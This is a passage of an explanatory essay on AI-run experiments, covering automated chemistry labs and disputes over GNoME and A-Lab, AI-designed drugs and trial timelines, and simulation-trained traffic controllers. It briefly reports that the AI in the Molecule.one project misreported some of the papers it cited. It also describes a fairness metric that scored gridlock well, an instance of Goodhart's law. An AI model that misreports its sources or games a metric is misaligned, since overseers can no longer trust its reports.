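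More robots probably wouldn't have shortened the wait much. Molecule.one says in *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) that its laboratory was running 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, 384 reactions use about five hours of capacity, but the results took six days. Planning took half an hour, so speeding it up would have saved less than that, but a planner that knew about the incompatibility could have saved more than a week.

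People who expect intelligence to replace experiments can therefore cite this case, since a better chemist might have known or worked out the missing fact about two particular ingredients. The researchers think more computing power would fix some of the system's weaknesses. But several trained chemists had looked at the plan and missed the problem too, and nobody knew which fact was missing until the experiments failed.

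The reaction's practical value is still uncertain, and industry has yet to test the method. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the project produced 52 compounds, of which 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, and that one reagent costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that the companies call the work near-autonomous. They have published it as a preprint on ChemRxiv, where chemists post papers before peer review.

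### Were the predicted crystals real, and were they new?

An earlier dispute was about whether AI had discovered new materials at all. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network trained on calculated energies, had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 380,000 looked stable, meaning that, according to the calculations, they wouldn't break down into other known materials. DeepMind described this as a roughly tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials.

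Predicting that a crystal is stable doesn't show how to make it, or whether anyone can. SciTechDaily reported that, according to DeepMind's Ekin Dogus Cubuk, outside researchers had already verified more than 736 of the structures in independent experiments. These matches are evidence that the network can recognise stable crystals. But 736 is about 0.2 per cent of the 380,000 structures, and the researchers hadn't chosen those crystals as a representative sample. The count also leaves out any predicted crystals that somebody tried and failed to make.

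In a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined DeepMind's predictions and found few that were new, believable and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the predicted compounds materials, because nobody had shown that they had a function. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to hundreds of the structures that other scientists had made.

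On the day of the GNoME announcement, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that could make predicted crystals. Software trained on published papers chose the recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and ground up the products. An instrument then recorded how each product scattered X-rays, and software identified the crystals present from the pattern. If the intended crystal made up less than half of the product, the laboratory tried another recipe. The researchers reported that A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

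Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues went through the X-ray data by hand and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. In some cases the software's match to the data was too poor to identify the product. In others, chemists already knew the compound. The most common problem was disorder, which the team thought explained about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

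A crystal with two metals can be ordered, with each metal in its own fixed positions, or disordered, with both sharing the same positions at random. GNoME and similar methods predicted ordered crystals, but chemists had already made the disordered version of many of them. Heat favours disorder. At 1,200 kelvin, mixing two metals evenly over the same positions lowers the free energy by RT ln 2, about 7 kilojoules per mole of those positions. If the ordered arrangement's energy advantage is smaller than that, the furnace will tend to produce the disordered one.

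X-rays can be used to distinguish the two, but the difference is easy to miss. They reflect strongly from a crystal at angles given by Bragg's law, λ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength and d is the distance over which the layers of atoms repeat. With a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and a repeat distance of 4 ångströms, the first peak appears when the detector is at 22.2 degrees (2θ) to the beam. If two metals alternate from layer to layer, the pattern repeats only every 8 ångströms, which adds a peak at 11.0 degrees that the disordered crystal doesn't have. But when the two metals scatter X-rays similarly, this extra peak is weak, and software that scores the overall match may accept the ordered structure even if the peak is missing.

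Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, replied that a person could analyse the samples more carefully, but that the purpose was to show what a laboratory could do by itself. This is a fair defence of the robots' work, since they did mix and heat powders for 17 days and often made something close to the intended compound. But it doesn't support the claim to 41 new compounds, which depended on the analysis. Whether the metals are ordered may not matter to someone who only wants a particular composition, but it does matter when counting new compounds.

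The Berkeley researchers later published an author correction, which *AI for Science in Space* (2026) lists in its references. In its 2026 account of the Google project, IT之家 reports that A-Lab succeeded in 36 of 57 attempts. The critics mainly disputed whether the compounds were new, which even the corrected count of successes would not settle.

### When the laboratory misreads its results

A-Lab's difficulty is a general one. New materials are rare, so even a fairly accurate test will produce many false discoveries when it checks thousands of samples. Suppose 50 of 1,000 samples contain a new compound. If the software recognises 95 per cent of these and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the others, it will report about 48 true discoveries and 95 false ones, so two-thirds of its reported discoveries will be wrong.

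The laboratory needs a stricter test or a second, independent one, because making more samples increases the number of false discoveries in proportion. For example, a chemist could compare a sample's X-ray pattern with those of known disordered compounds, or send the most promising samples for a slower measurement.

Misreadings do further damage in a closed-loop system because the software uses them to choose the next experiment. If an air bubble makes one droplet look bright, the model raises its predictions for similar recipes, and the laboratory tests those in its next few experiments. Repeating the recipe would expose an error caused by a bubble, but not one caused by a permanent fault in the instrument. In the Google project, the software correctly detected that the nitrogen was still present, but chemists had to explain why.

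*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) presents an AI agent with limited authority that is meant to connect the analysis of results with the design of the next experiment. Any such agent needs to recognise failed runs, because an optimiser that mistakes a blocked tube for a bad recipe will avoid recipes that might have worked.

### What chemists still do

In all these projects, people set the goal and supplied much of the knowledge that narrowed the search. The researchers chose PoLARIS's starting materials and set brightness as its goal. Adesiji and colleagues point out that comparisons of algorithms often leave out the experiments needed to build the laboratory and choose the range of recipes to search. An algorithm can find the best recipe within that range, but it can't determine whether an ingredient outside the range would work better.

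AI is taking over some of this work. In a project with OpenAI that Molecule.one reported in June 2026, GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and the hypothesis, which was that a mild oxidant would improve a reaction drug chemists use to join nitrogen to carbon. OpenAI says the laboratory ran 10,080 reactions. According to R&D World, people wrote the prompts, made small corrections and gave the final approval. Chemists then repeated some of the reactions by hand, in larger quantities. The yield was higher for 11 of the 14 pairs of starting compounds they tried, and more than doubled for eight. These repeats were a useful check because reactions that work at microlitre scale can fail at larger volumes.

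Analysis and planning already take up little of the time in such projects. In a two-month project, GPT-5 designed biology experiments for robots at the Boston company Ginkgo Bioworks. It needed about an hour per cycle to analyse the data and propose the next experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

The remaining work is hard to automate. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told TechCrunch that ordinary laboratories depend on people in many small ways that nobody notices until a robot takes over, and that automating one step tends to create a bottleneck at the next. His company therefore built its laboratory from scratch with AI as the main user.

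The scientists who supervised the Google project aren't ready to let the AI do all the work. They found that it misreported some of the papers it cited and missed the clash between ingredients. Stan Jastrzębski, one of Molecule.one's founders, hopes that AI will eventually run tens of thousands of rounds of experiments by itself and come up with ideas that people wouldn't have had. In October, though, a chemist had to find out why the first round had failed before the second could succeed. A laboratory running a thousand such projects at once would need many chemists or software that can diagnose its own mistakes.

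## What happens when a result takes years, as in medicine?

A chemist can usually tell within days whether a reaction worked, but a doctor may need years to tell whether a drug keeps patients alive, because the disease has to run its course in people who take the drug and people who don't. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the average time to develop a drug at 12 to 15 years, and most candidates fail. AI has shortened some of the computer and laboratory work, but there is little sign yet that it has shortened the trials in patients or made them more likely to succeed.

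### From target to approval

Researchers start by choosing a target, usually a protein that they think drives the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test it on cells and animals. If the molecule still looks promising, it moves on to trials in people, which have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures for the phases, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

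| Phase | People | Question | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

At these rates, about 6 in 100 candidates get through all three phases. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success*, a Reuters report, puts the share that regulators approve at around 12 per cent, little changed in decades. Cancer drugs do worse, with a less than 5 per cent chance of passing all three phases, which take an average of 10.8 years, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

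Medical results can take years partly because some diseases progress slowly. Shaywitz (2026) points out in *AI in Drug R&D* that no amount of computing power can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster.

Some of it is statistical, because a handful of outcomes can't separate a drug's effect from luck. For a trial that compares death rates in two equal groups, a standard formula is

deaths needed = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

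where h is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If the drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, h is 0.75 and the trial needs about 380 deaths. If a tenth of the surviving patients die each year, 1,000 patients take about four and a half years to reach that number, and 2,000 patients take two.

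Larger trials therefore give faster answers, but finding the patients takes time. That delay is administrative, as are the delays from contracts with hospitals and the regulator's review. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who fears that companies will use AI for statistics and paperwork but enrol patients at hundreds of sites much as they do now.

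### Faster research or fewer failures?

Suppose a drug takes 13 years: six of research before trials, six of trials and the gaps between them, and one of review. If AI halves the research time and changes nothing else, the drug takes ten years, or 23 per cent less time. Even if the research were instant, the drug would still take seven years. The table compares faster research with doubling the success rate in Phase 2.

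| Change | Years to approval | Candidates that pass Phase 3, per 100 starting Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6 |
| Research takes half as long | 10 | 6 |
| Phase 2 success rises from 33% to 66% | 13 | 13 |
| Both | 10 | 13 |

Getting a drug three years earlier matters a great deal to anyone who is ill now. But after those three years, companies would produce no more new drugs per year than before unless they also paid for more trials. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would double the number of new drugs every year, although companies would have to run twice as many Phase 3 trials. Epistemic AI (2026), a company that analyses trial data, puts the cost of Phase 3 at $50 million to $250 million per drug.

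Shaywitz and his colleagues, led by Andreas Bender, reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026). Shaywitz says that when they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success, improving clinical success had the largest effect, especially around Phase 2. Much AI work is on the earlier problem of finding molecules that bind to a target, because plenty of data exist for it.

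### Do AI-designed drugs fail less often?

The newest count, from a 2026 cancer conference, is in Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*. They found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. A drug can complete a phase and still fail it, so these numbers don't give a success rate.

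*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports an earlier count, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024, in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1 and four of ten in Phase 2. The Phase 1 success rate is well above the usually quoted historical average of 40 to 65 per cent. But with only 24 drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97 per cent, so these results don't rule out the FDA's figure of 70 per cent.

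The true Phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares the 40 per cent with an industry average of 29 per cent, while other accounts call 40 per cent normal. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gave a newer figure of 45 per cent, also from limited data. Researchers would need about 140 completed Phase 2 trials to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40 per cent from a true rate of 29 per cent.

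AI might help in Phase 1 and not in Phase 2 because the two phases test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body handles it, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. A well-designed molecule for the wrong target will pass Phase 1 and fail Phase 2. Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, thinks choosing the wrong target is the main problem, because nobody understands human disease well enough for an AI to work out the right targets from existing knowledge. Bender suggests instead that the Phase 1 results have been good because AI companies have mostly chosen well-studied biology, where safety problems are rarer.

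DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its exploratory research took less than a year instead of the usual four and a half. Trials began in January 2020, and its developers abandoned it two years later. In 2025 Recursion, an AI drug company, dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, even though lesions had shrunk in 50 per cent of patients on the high dose, compared with 28 per cent on placebo.

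Companies also stop trials for reasons unrelated to the drug. Epistemic AI found that the share of late-stage trials ending early rose from 11 to 22 per cent between 2013 and 2023, mainly because of business decisions such as mergers and changed priorities. A list of abandoned AI drugs therefore overstates how often the science failed.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the closest to approval is Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, though it's debatable whether AI designed it. Takeda's research chief told Reuters that the target came from human genetics and that machine learning helped to refine the molecule. The FDA is due to decide on the pill in early 2027. In Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine, AI chooses which features of each patient's tumour to target. The vaccine succeeded in a Phase 3 trial in 2026.

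### What a trial of 71 patients can show

The label fits rentosertib better, because the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Patients survive an average of only three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial.

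Insilico's paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took about 18 months to get from discovering the target to choosing a drug candidate. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, says that traditional methods would have taken three to four years. Insilico then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

The next trial, described in Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*, was a small Phase 2 study of 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

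AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives wide 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average change in lung function, from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres on the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 on placebo. The groups differed by 118.7 millilitres, with a margin of error of roughly 130 (the square root of 87.5² + 95.9²), so the drug's true advantage could be anything from about −11 to 249 millilitres. Testing three dosing schedules also made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance. But lung function improved more at higher doses, as one would expect if the drug works.

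The trial mainly tested safety, and the safety results were encouraging, since liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium were rare. But only about 53 patients took the drug, so a side effect that none of them had could still affect one patient in 18. The data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug extends life.

A Phase 3 trial that began in 2026 will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The trial lasts more than three years even though each patient takes the drug for only one, probably in large part because of the time needed to recruit patients. Faster recruitment could save more time than AI saved in choosing the molecule. Even in 2029, the main result will be the decline in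 lung function, which is a proxy for what patients care about.

### Early signs in place of final outcomes

Doctors call a proxy measure of this kind a surrogate marker. A patient's cholesterol level, for example, can stand in for the risk of a heart attack. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The agency generally requires a later trial to confirm the benefit, and can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

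The later trial sometimes shows that a drug improved the marker without helping patients. Novartis's pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, but in September 2026 the company said the drug hadn't reduced the risk of a major heart attack or stroke. The result was worse for encainide and flecainide, which doctors gave to heart-attack survivors in the late 1980s. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, so the treatment seemed sensible. But in a trial of 1,498 patients, 63 of the 755 who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

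Cancer researchers often measure how long a drug delays tumour growth. In November 2026, a trial found that ivonescimab with chemotherapy delayed the progression of lung cancer longer than an established combination did, but it was unclear whether patients also lived longer (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*).

AI might find better markers, but checking that a marker predicts the outcome requires data on both, so the first trials to use a new marker save no time. Shaywitz, who worked on such markers at Merck, says that it took a lot of evidence to persuade a company to cancel a drug because of a marker, and that persuading a regulator to accept a marker in place of an outcome is far harder. Companies also have less reason to pay for this validation, because it may help their competitors as much as themselves.

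### Adaptive trials, organs on chips and simulated patients

An adaptive trial is a closed-loop system because it uses early results from patients to change its later stages, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. The FDA accepts such designs if the researchers fix the rules in advance and control the rate of false positives. Without that control, a team that tests its data five times at the usual 5 per cent threshold has about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive.

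Adapting a trial works only if results arrive while patients are still joining. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments took only about three months to find that the steroid dexamethasone saves lives, because it measured deaths after 28 days and hospitals had thousands of patients. If the rentosertib trial recruited everyone within a year, the last patient would join before anyone had finished treatment, so the 52-week results would come too late to change anyone's dose.

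An organ on a chip is a small device in which living human cells grow with fluid flowing past them. In a 2022 test on 27 drugs, liver chips detected 87 per cent of those that harm the liver and raised no false alarms. Since 2022, US law has allowed companies to use such methods in place of some animal tests. Chips could keep harmful drugs out of Phase 1 trials, but no regulator accepts a chip result as proof that a drug works in people. A chip that lasts a few weeks also can't reproduce a disease that develops over decades.

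Simulated patients would save the most time if they worked, since some simulations take a month or less. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen company, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results came out, and five of the first six were right. This is a much fairer test than explaining results afterwards, but someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right 11 per cent of the time. The company wrongly predicted that pelacarsen would succeed, and later said this was because its model had ignored inherited differences in the size of lipoprotein(a).

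Regulators accept simulation only in supporting roles. Since 2022 the European Medicines Agency has allowed researchers to predict how each patient would do without the drug and adjust the trial's results for that prediction. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of about r², so a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by about a quarter. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US FDA asks developers to show that an AI model is credible for the specific use they intend. Singh reports that the first AI tool the FDA qualified for drug trials, in December 2025, helps pathologists score liver biopsies.

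The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt says that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, though he wouldn't be surprised if Phase 3 results were predictable in five years. BioinvestGPT has already made some harder forecasts that can be checked against trial results. It predicts that Takeda's zasocitinib will fail in two bowel diseases and that Biogen's litifilimab will fail in the most common type of lupus. Takeda's research chief disagrees about zasocitinib. Biogen's head of clinical development for immunology warns that an algorithm trained on past lupus trials could be prone to predicting failure, because regulators have only ever approved two biologic drugs for the disease.

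## Do traffic controllers trained in simulation work on real roads?

Traffic gives quicker feedback than medicine, because a badly timed signal can cause a queue within minutes. But a city can't let an untrained program practise on real traffic, so researchers train signal controllers in simulators. In a large 2026 benchmark, also run entirely in simulators, these controllers generally did worse when conditions differed from their training, and some brought traffic almost to a halt. On real roads, cities have mostly chosen more cautious systems, and even their effects are hard to measure.

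### Learning to run a junction

Most traffic signals follow fixed rules. A fixed-time signal repeats a preset plan, and an actuated signal uses detectors to lengthen or shorten the green light within set limits. A learned controller instead gets its rule from reinforcement learning.

Suppose the east–west road has a green light and 12 cars are waiting on the north–south road. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the number of cars in each lane, and sometimes their speeds. It then keeps the current phase (the set of movements that have a green light) or switches to another. Its reward might be minus the number of waiting cars, so shorter queues give a higher reward. One common design uses a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each choice. If the estimates are −140 for keeping the phase and −95 for switching, the controller switches.

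Ten seconds later, 11 cars are waiting, and the network estimates −80 for the best choice from there. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value of changing the lights works out to −11 + 0.95 × (−80) = −87, so training moves the earlier estimate of −95 towards −87. After many thousands of these corrections, the network may learn not to change the lights for a single car, because nobody moves for several seconds while they change.

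In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave each controller 200 hours of simulated traffic before testing it. Getting as much rush-hour practice at a real junction, with one morning rush hour per weekday, would take 40 weeks. During that time, the controller's early mistakes would cause jams and tempt impatient drivers to run red lights.

*Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) describes a controller trained for a junction in Kuwait using real hourly traffic counts. In simulation, it cut average delay by 46 per cent compared with a fixed-time signal and by 34 per cent compared with an actuated one, and it kept its advantage when traffic was 15 per cent heavier or lighter. Alsaqabi did not test it on a real road, so we don't know how it would perform in conditions the simulator leaves out.

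### Four ways a simulator can be wrong

Al Rafi and colleagues built Sim2Signal to study the causes of the simulation gap one at a time. They train controllers in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and test them in another, SUMO, which stands in for the real world. This lets them measure exactly how much each difference worsens a controller's performance, which would be nearly impossible on a real street, but none of their results come from a real road. Their ten networks have between one and 16 signals and copy places in Arizona, Germany and China. Before introducing any deliberate differences, the researchers adjusted the simulators until a controller's average journey times in the two differed by no more than about 19 seconds.

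The observation gap is the difference between what the controller can measure in simulation and on real roads. If a detector on the north–south road fails and reports zero, the controller doesn't detect the 12 waiting cars and may keep them at a red light. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors, a quarter of which reported no data. They also tested noisy readings and detectors that cover only the last 10 to 100 metres before the junction.

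The action gap is the difference between what the controller requests and what the signal does. If the signal has a minimum green time, a request to change too early has no effect. Some signals show a countdown before they change. With a 20-second countdown and a decision every ten seconds, two decisions are always waiting to take effect, and the queue of cars that prompted them may have cleared by the time the lights change.

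The transition gap is a difference in how traffic moves. In the benchmark's snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6. A car starting from rest takes 8.9 seconds instead of 3.9 to travel 20 metres, so a green light that would clear the queue at the higher acceleration leaves cars behind in snow.

The reward gap is a difference between what counts as success in training and on real roads. A controller trained to shorten queues may be used in a city that also cares about exhaust fumes and near-collisions, which CityFlow can't calculate. Al Rafi and colleagues had trouble specifying a goal like these. They first scored fairness by comparing how many cars each road had let through, but gridlock scored better than a fair controller because every road was equally stuck. They fixed this case of Goodhart's law by adding a penalty for waiting.

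### How much did the controllers lose?

The researchers first moved each controller to the second simulator without any remedy. Countdown delays hurt performance the most, followed by faulty measurements and altered driving, while restrictions on changing phase did some of the least harm. The losses also varied enormously between road networks. The table gives average journey times, in seconds, for a DQN controller when detectors cover only the last 100 metres before each junction, the mildest detection limit in the benchmark.

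| Network | In the training simulator | Limited detectors, no remedy | Limited detectors, best remedy | Fixed-time signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, one junction | 118 | 2,333 | 127 | 183 |
| Tempe, one junction | 143 | 179 | 155 | 198 |
| Cologne, one junction | 42 | 59 | 52 | 114 |
| Ingolstadt, one junction | 30 | 36 | 36 | 54 |
| Hangzhou, 16 junctions | 355 | 951 | 800 | 559 |

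In Bullhead City, the junction jammed when the learned controller ran without a remedy. Only 81 cars got through in an hour, compared with more than 1,370 under the best remedy. A fixed-time signal would have done far better than the controller alone, because it doesn't use detectors. The learned controller easily beat the fixed-time signal in Cologne even without a remedy, but lost to it in Hangzhou even with one.

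Congestion explains some of this variation. If a road receives 850 cars an hour and poor signal choices cut its capacity from 900 to 800, the queue grows by 50 cars every hour. A road that receives 400 cars an hour would still have plenty of room after the same cut. Al Rafi and colleagues found that the largest losses tended to be on congested networks, although Tempe's single junction was an exception. They ranked congestion by journey time, which also depends on road length, so the comparison is rough.

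The type of controller can also matter. In the Bullhead City test, PressLight, which is based on the difference between the queues before and after a junction, lost about ten seconds, while DQN lost more than 2,200. This was an extreme case. When each design was used with its best remedy, their losses were within a factor of two of each other in 76 per cent of comparisons.

Each result also comes from a single run. At four of the five single junctions, DQN's journey times were identical whether each detector had a 5 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of failing, probably because the same detectors failed both times. The results could have been quite different if other detectors had failed.

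### Which remedies helped?

Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 remedies across 33 settings. Some train the controller under many different conditions so that it tolerates a change, while others estimate what has changed and correct for it. Estimating the change usually worked better.

Controllers trained with a countdown delay that still reacted to the current queue recovered little of the loss the delay caused. Methods that predicted the queue at the moment the lights would change removed most of the loss, even when they assumed a 20-second delay and the real one was 60 seconds. Restrictions on changing phase were also fairly easy to handle. It helped to add software that rules out forbidden changes and picks the controller's highest-ranked choice from the rest.

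No remedy for the other three gaps worked everywhere. For faulty measurements, reconstructing the true reading gave the best typical result. But when each detector at the Tempe junction had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the controller averaged 155 seconds with no remedy and 233 seconds with the best one. For the reward gap, only the method that inferred the city's priorities from its overall scores did better than no remedy. It had an advantage because only it could fall back on the original controller.

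Some of these remedies would be slow to apply on a real road. They use up to 100 hours of traffic from SUMO, the simulator that stands in for the real world. SUMO can generate that quickly, but a city using one rush hour per weekday would need 20 weeks, with an unfinished controller running the junction throughout. For most remedies, the researchers reported the average of the five best versions, which a city could identify only by trying them on traffic.

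MaxPressure, a simple rule that needs no training, sometimes does as well as a trained controller. It gives the green light to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. With fairly severe sensor noise in Bullhead City, it averaged 130 seconds, compared with 135 for the best remedy and 1,448 for the untreated DQN. Under the same noise in Cologne, the untreated DQN did better, averaging 59 seconds compared with 90 for MaxPressure.

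Real roads could be harder than the benchmark, which introduces one type of gap between simulation and reality at a time and leaves out pedestrians and lane closures. They could also be easier, because some of the benchmark's settings are deliberately extreme, such as a 70 per cent chance that each detector fails.

### What cities use instead

Since the late twentieth century, many cities have used adaptive signals, which measure traffic and adjust their own timing within minutes. SCOOT, a British system, shifts the end of a green light by a few seconds at a time and can change the length of the whole cycle every few minutes. The computer follows a method that engineers wrote, so it doesn't need to learn by trial and error in real traffic.

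Alsaqabi says that such systems can shorten travel times by up to 10 to 20 per cent when engineers calibrate them properly. But they require many detectors, central computers and regular attention from staff, which helps explain why they control only a small share of US signals. In the early 2010s the Federal Highway Administration put that share at less than 1 per cent.

Google's Green Light relies on people to change the signals. Google Research's *Green Light* explains that the system uses driving data from Google Maps to infer a signal's current timing and suggest improvements. City engineers review each suggestion and can install it in as little as five minutes. Google then measures the effect and sends the city a report a few weeks later. The changes are small. Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025) describes one that extended a green light by seven seconds and another nearby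 by three.

Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, describes the advantages of this approach in Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. Boston had the system working within weeks because the city didn't have to connect it to the signals. The software sometimes misjudges the phases at complicated junctions, and engineers catch these mistakes. They can also reject a change that would speed up cars but keep pedestrians waiting outside a railway station. In the benchmark's terms, people deal with much of the action and reward gaps before a suggestion takes effect.

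Google says early numbers indicate a potential for up to 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower greenhouse gas emissions. The 30 per cent figure is not a forecast for a typical junction. According to a footnote, the carbon savings are based on early averages from coordinated junctions and on a model that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle.

Boston's results confirm this. After a 2024 pilot with only four changes, the City of Boston announced over 50 per cent less stop-and-go traffic at two junctions. By May 2025 the city had made changes at 114 junctions, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports averages of 13.5 per cent less delay and 20 per cent fewer unnecessary stops. Two of the best junctions had 33 and 34 per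 cent fewer stops, so Google's figure is closer to the results at Boston's best junctions than to the city's average.

Boston brought in the traffic-data company INRIX, which the city says evaluates the results of the changes together with Google and the city's own traffic centre. This is better than relying on Google alone, but it isn't fully independent. The city's announcement also includes no comparison with similar junctions that kept their old timings.

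Franklin-Hodge later reported that Boston reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they hadn't helped or had made things worse. He still gave 13 per cent as the average reduction in delay at modified junctions. If that average covers only the changes Boston kept, the benefit across all the junctions it tried is closer to 9 per cent. But because feedback came within weeks, the city could undo its mistakes.

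Some of the opportunities Green Light found turned out to be broken detectors or wrongly configured signals. Fixing those is useful, but gives little evidence of how well the software chooses timings. Franklin-Hodge also warns that improving one junction can move its queue to another with less room, which the system may not detect because it doesn't analyse whole networks.

### A hundred cars on a Tennessee motorway

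In some field tests, a program trained in simulation has controlled real vehicles to try to remove stop-and-go waves. These waves form on busy roads when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder. A car that leaves a larger gap and keeps a steadier speed can absorb the wave instead of passing it on.

An earlier experiment tried this with one automated car among human drivers on a circular track. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), fuel use across all the vehicles fell by 43 per cent and heavy braking by 98 per cent. The track was an easy case because no other car could join or pull into the gap from another lane.

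In November 2022, researchers tested 100 cars with learned controllers on the I-24 motorway near Nashville. Jang, Lee and Bayen (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, call it the largest field test of traffic-smoothing vehicles up to 2023. A person sat at the wheel of each car while the controller adjusted its speed. To narrow the gap between simulation and real roads, the researchers had trained a controller on recordings of real journeys along I-24. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this controller cut fuel use by more than 15 per cent in simulations with large stop-and-go waves.

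In a March 2025 blog post, the Berkeley researchers estimated that the road test had cut energy use by 15 to 20 per cent around the 100 controlled cars. This suggests that the training carried over to real traffic. But the estimate doesn't cover the whole motorway, and the researchers couldn't repeat the same mornings without the controlled cars for comparison.

The benefit may not depend on machine learning either. In the same experiment, a car followed a formula written by people. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that this single car, in one of four lanes, made the surrounding traffic's speed steadier, based on data from roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle.

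Researchers have since used controllers trained in a simulator to set variable speed limits on I-24 (*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, 2024). Setting speed limits is a safer way to try a learned controller than running traffic signals, because a poor speed limit usually does less harm than a signal that blocks a junction.

### Why is it hard to measure an improvement?

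Traffic changes from day to day with the weather, school holidays and roadworks. Suppose delay at a junction averages 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 12 seconds between days. If days are independent, the number of days a city must measure both before and after a change is

days in each period = 2 × (2.8 × 12 / improvement in seconds)²

As in the drug trials, the 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. A 13.5 per cent improvement is about 8 seconds, so the city needs 35 weekdays, or seven weeks, in each period. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement would take about 50 weeks before and 50 after, and a new office block might change the traffic in that time.

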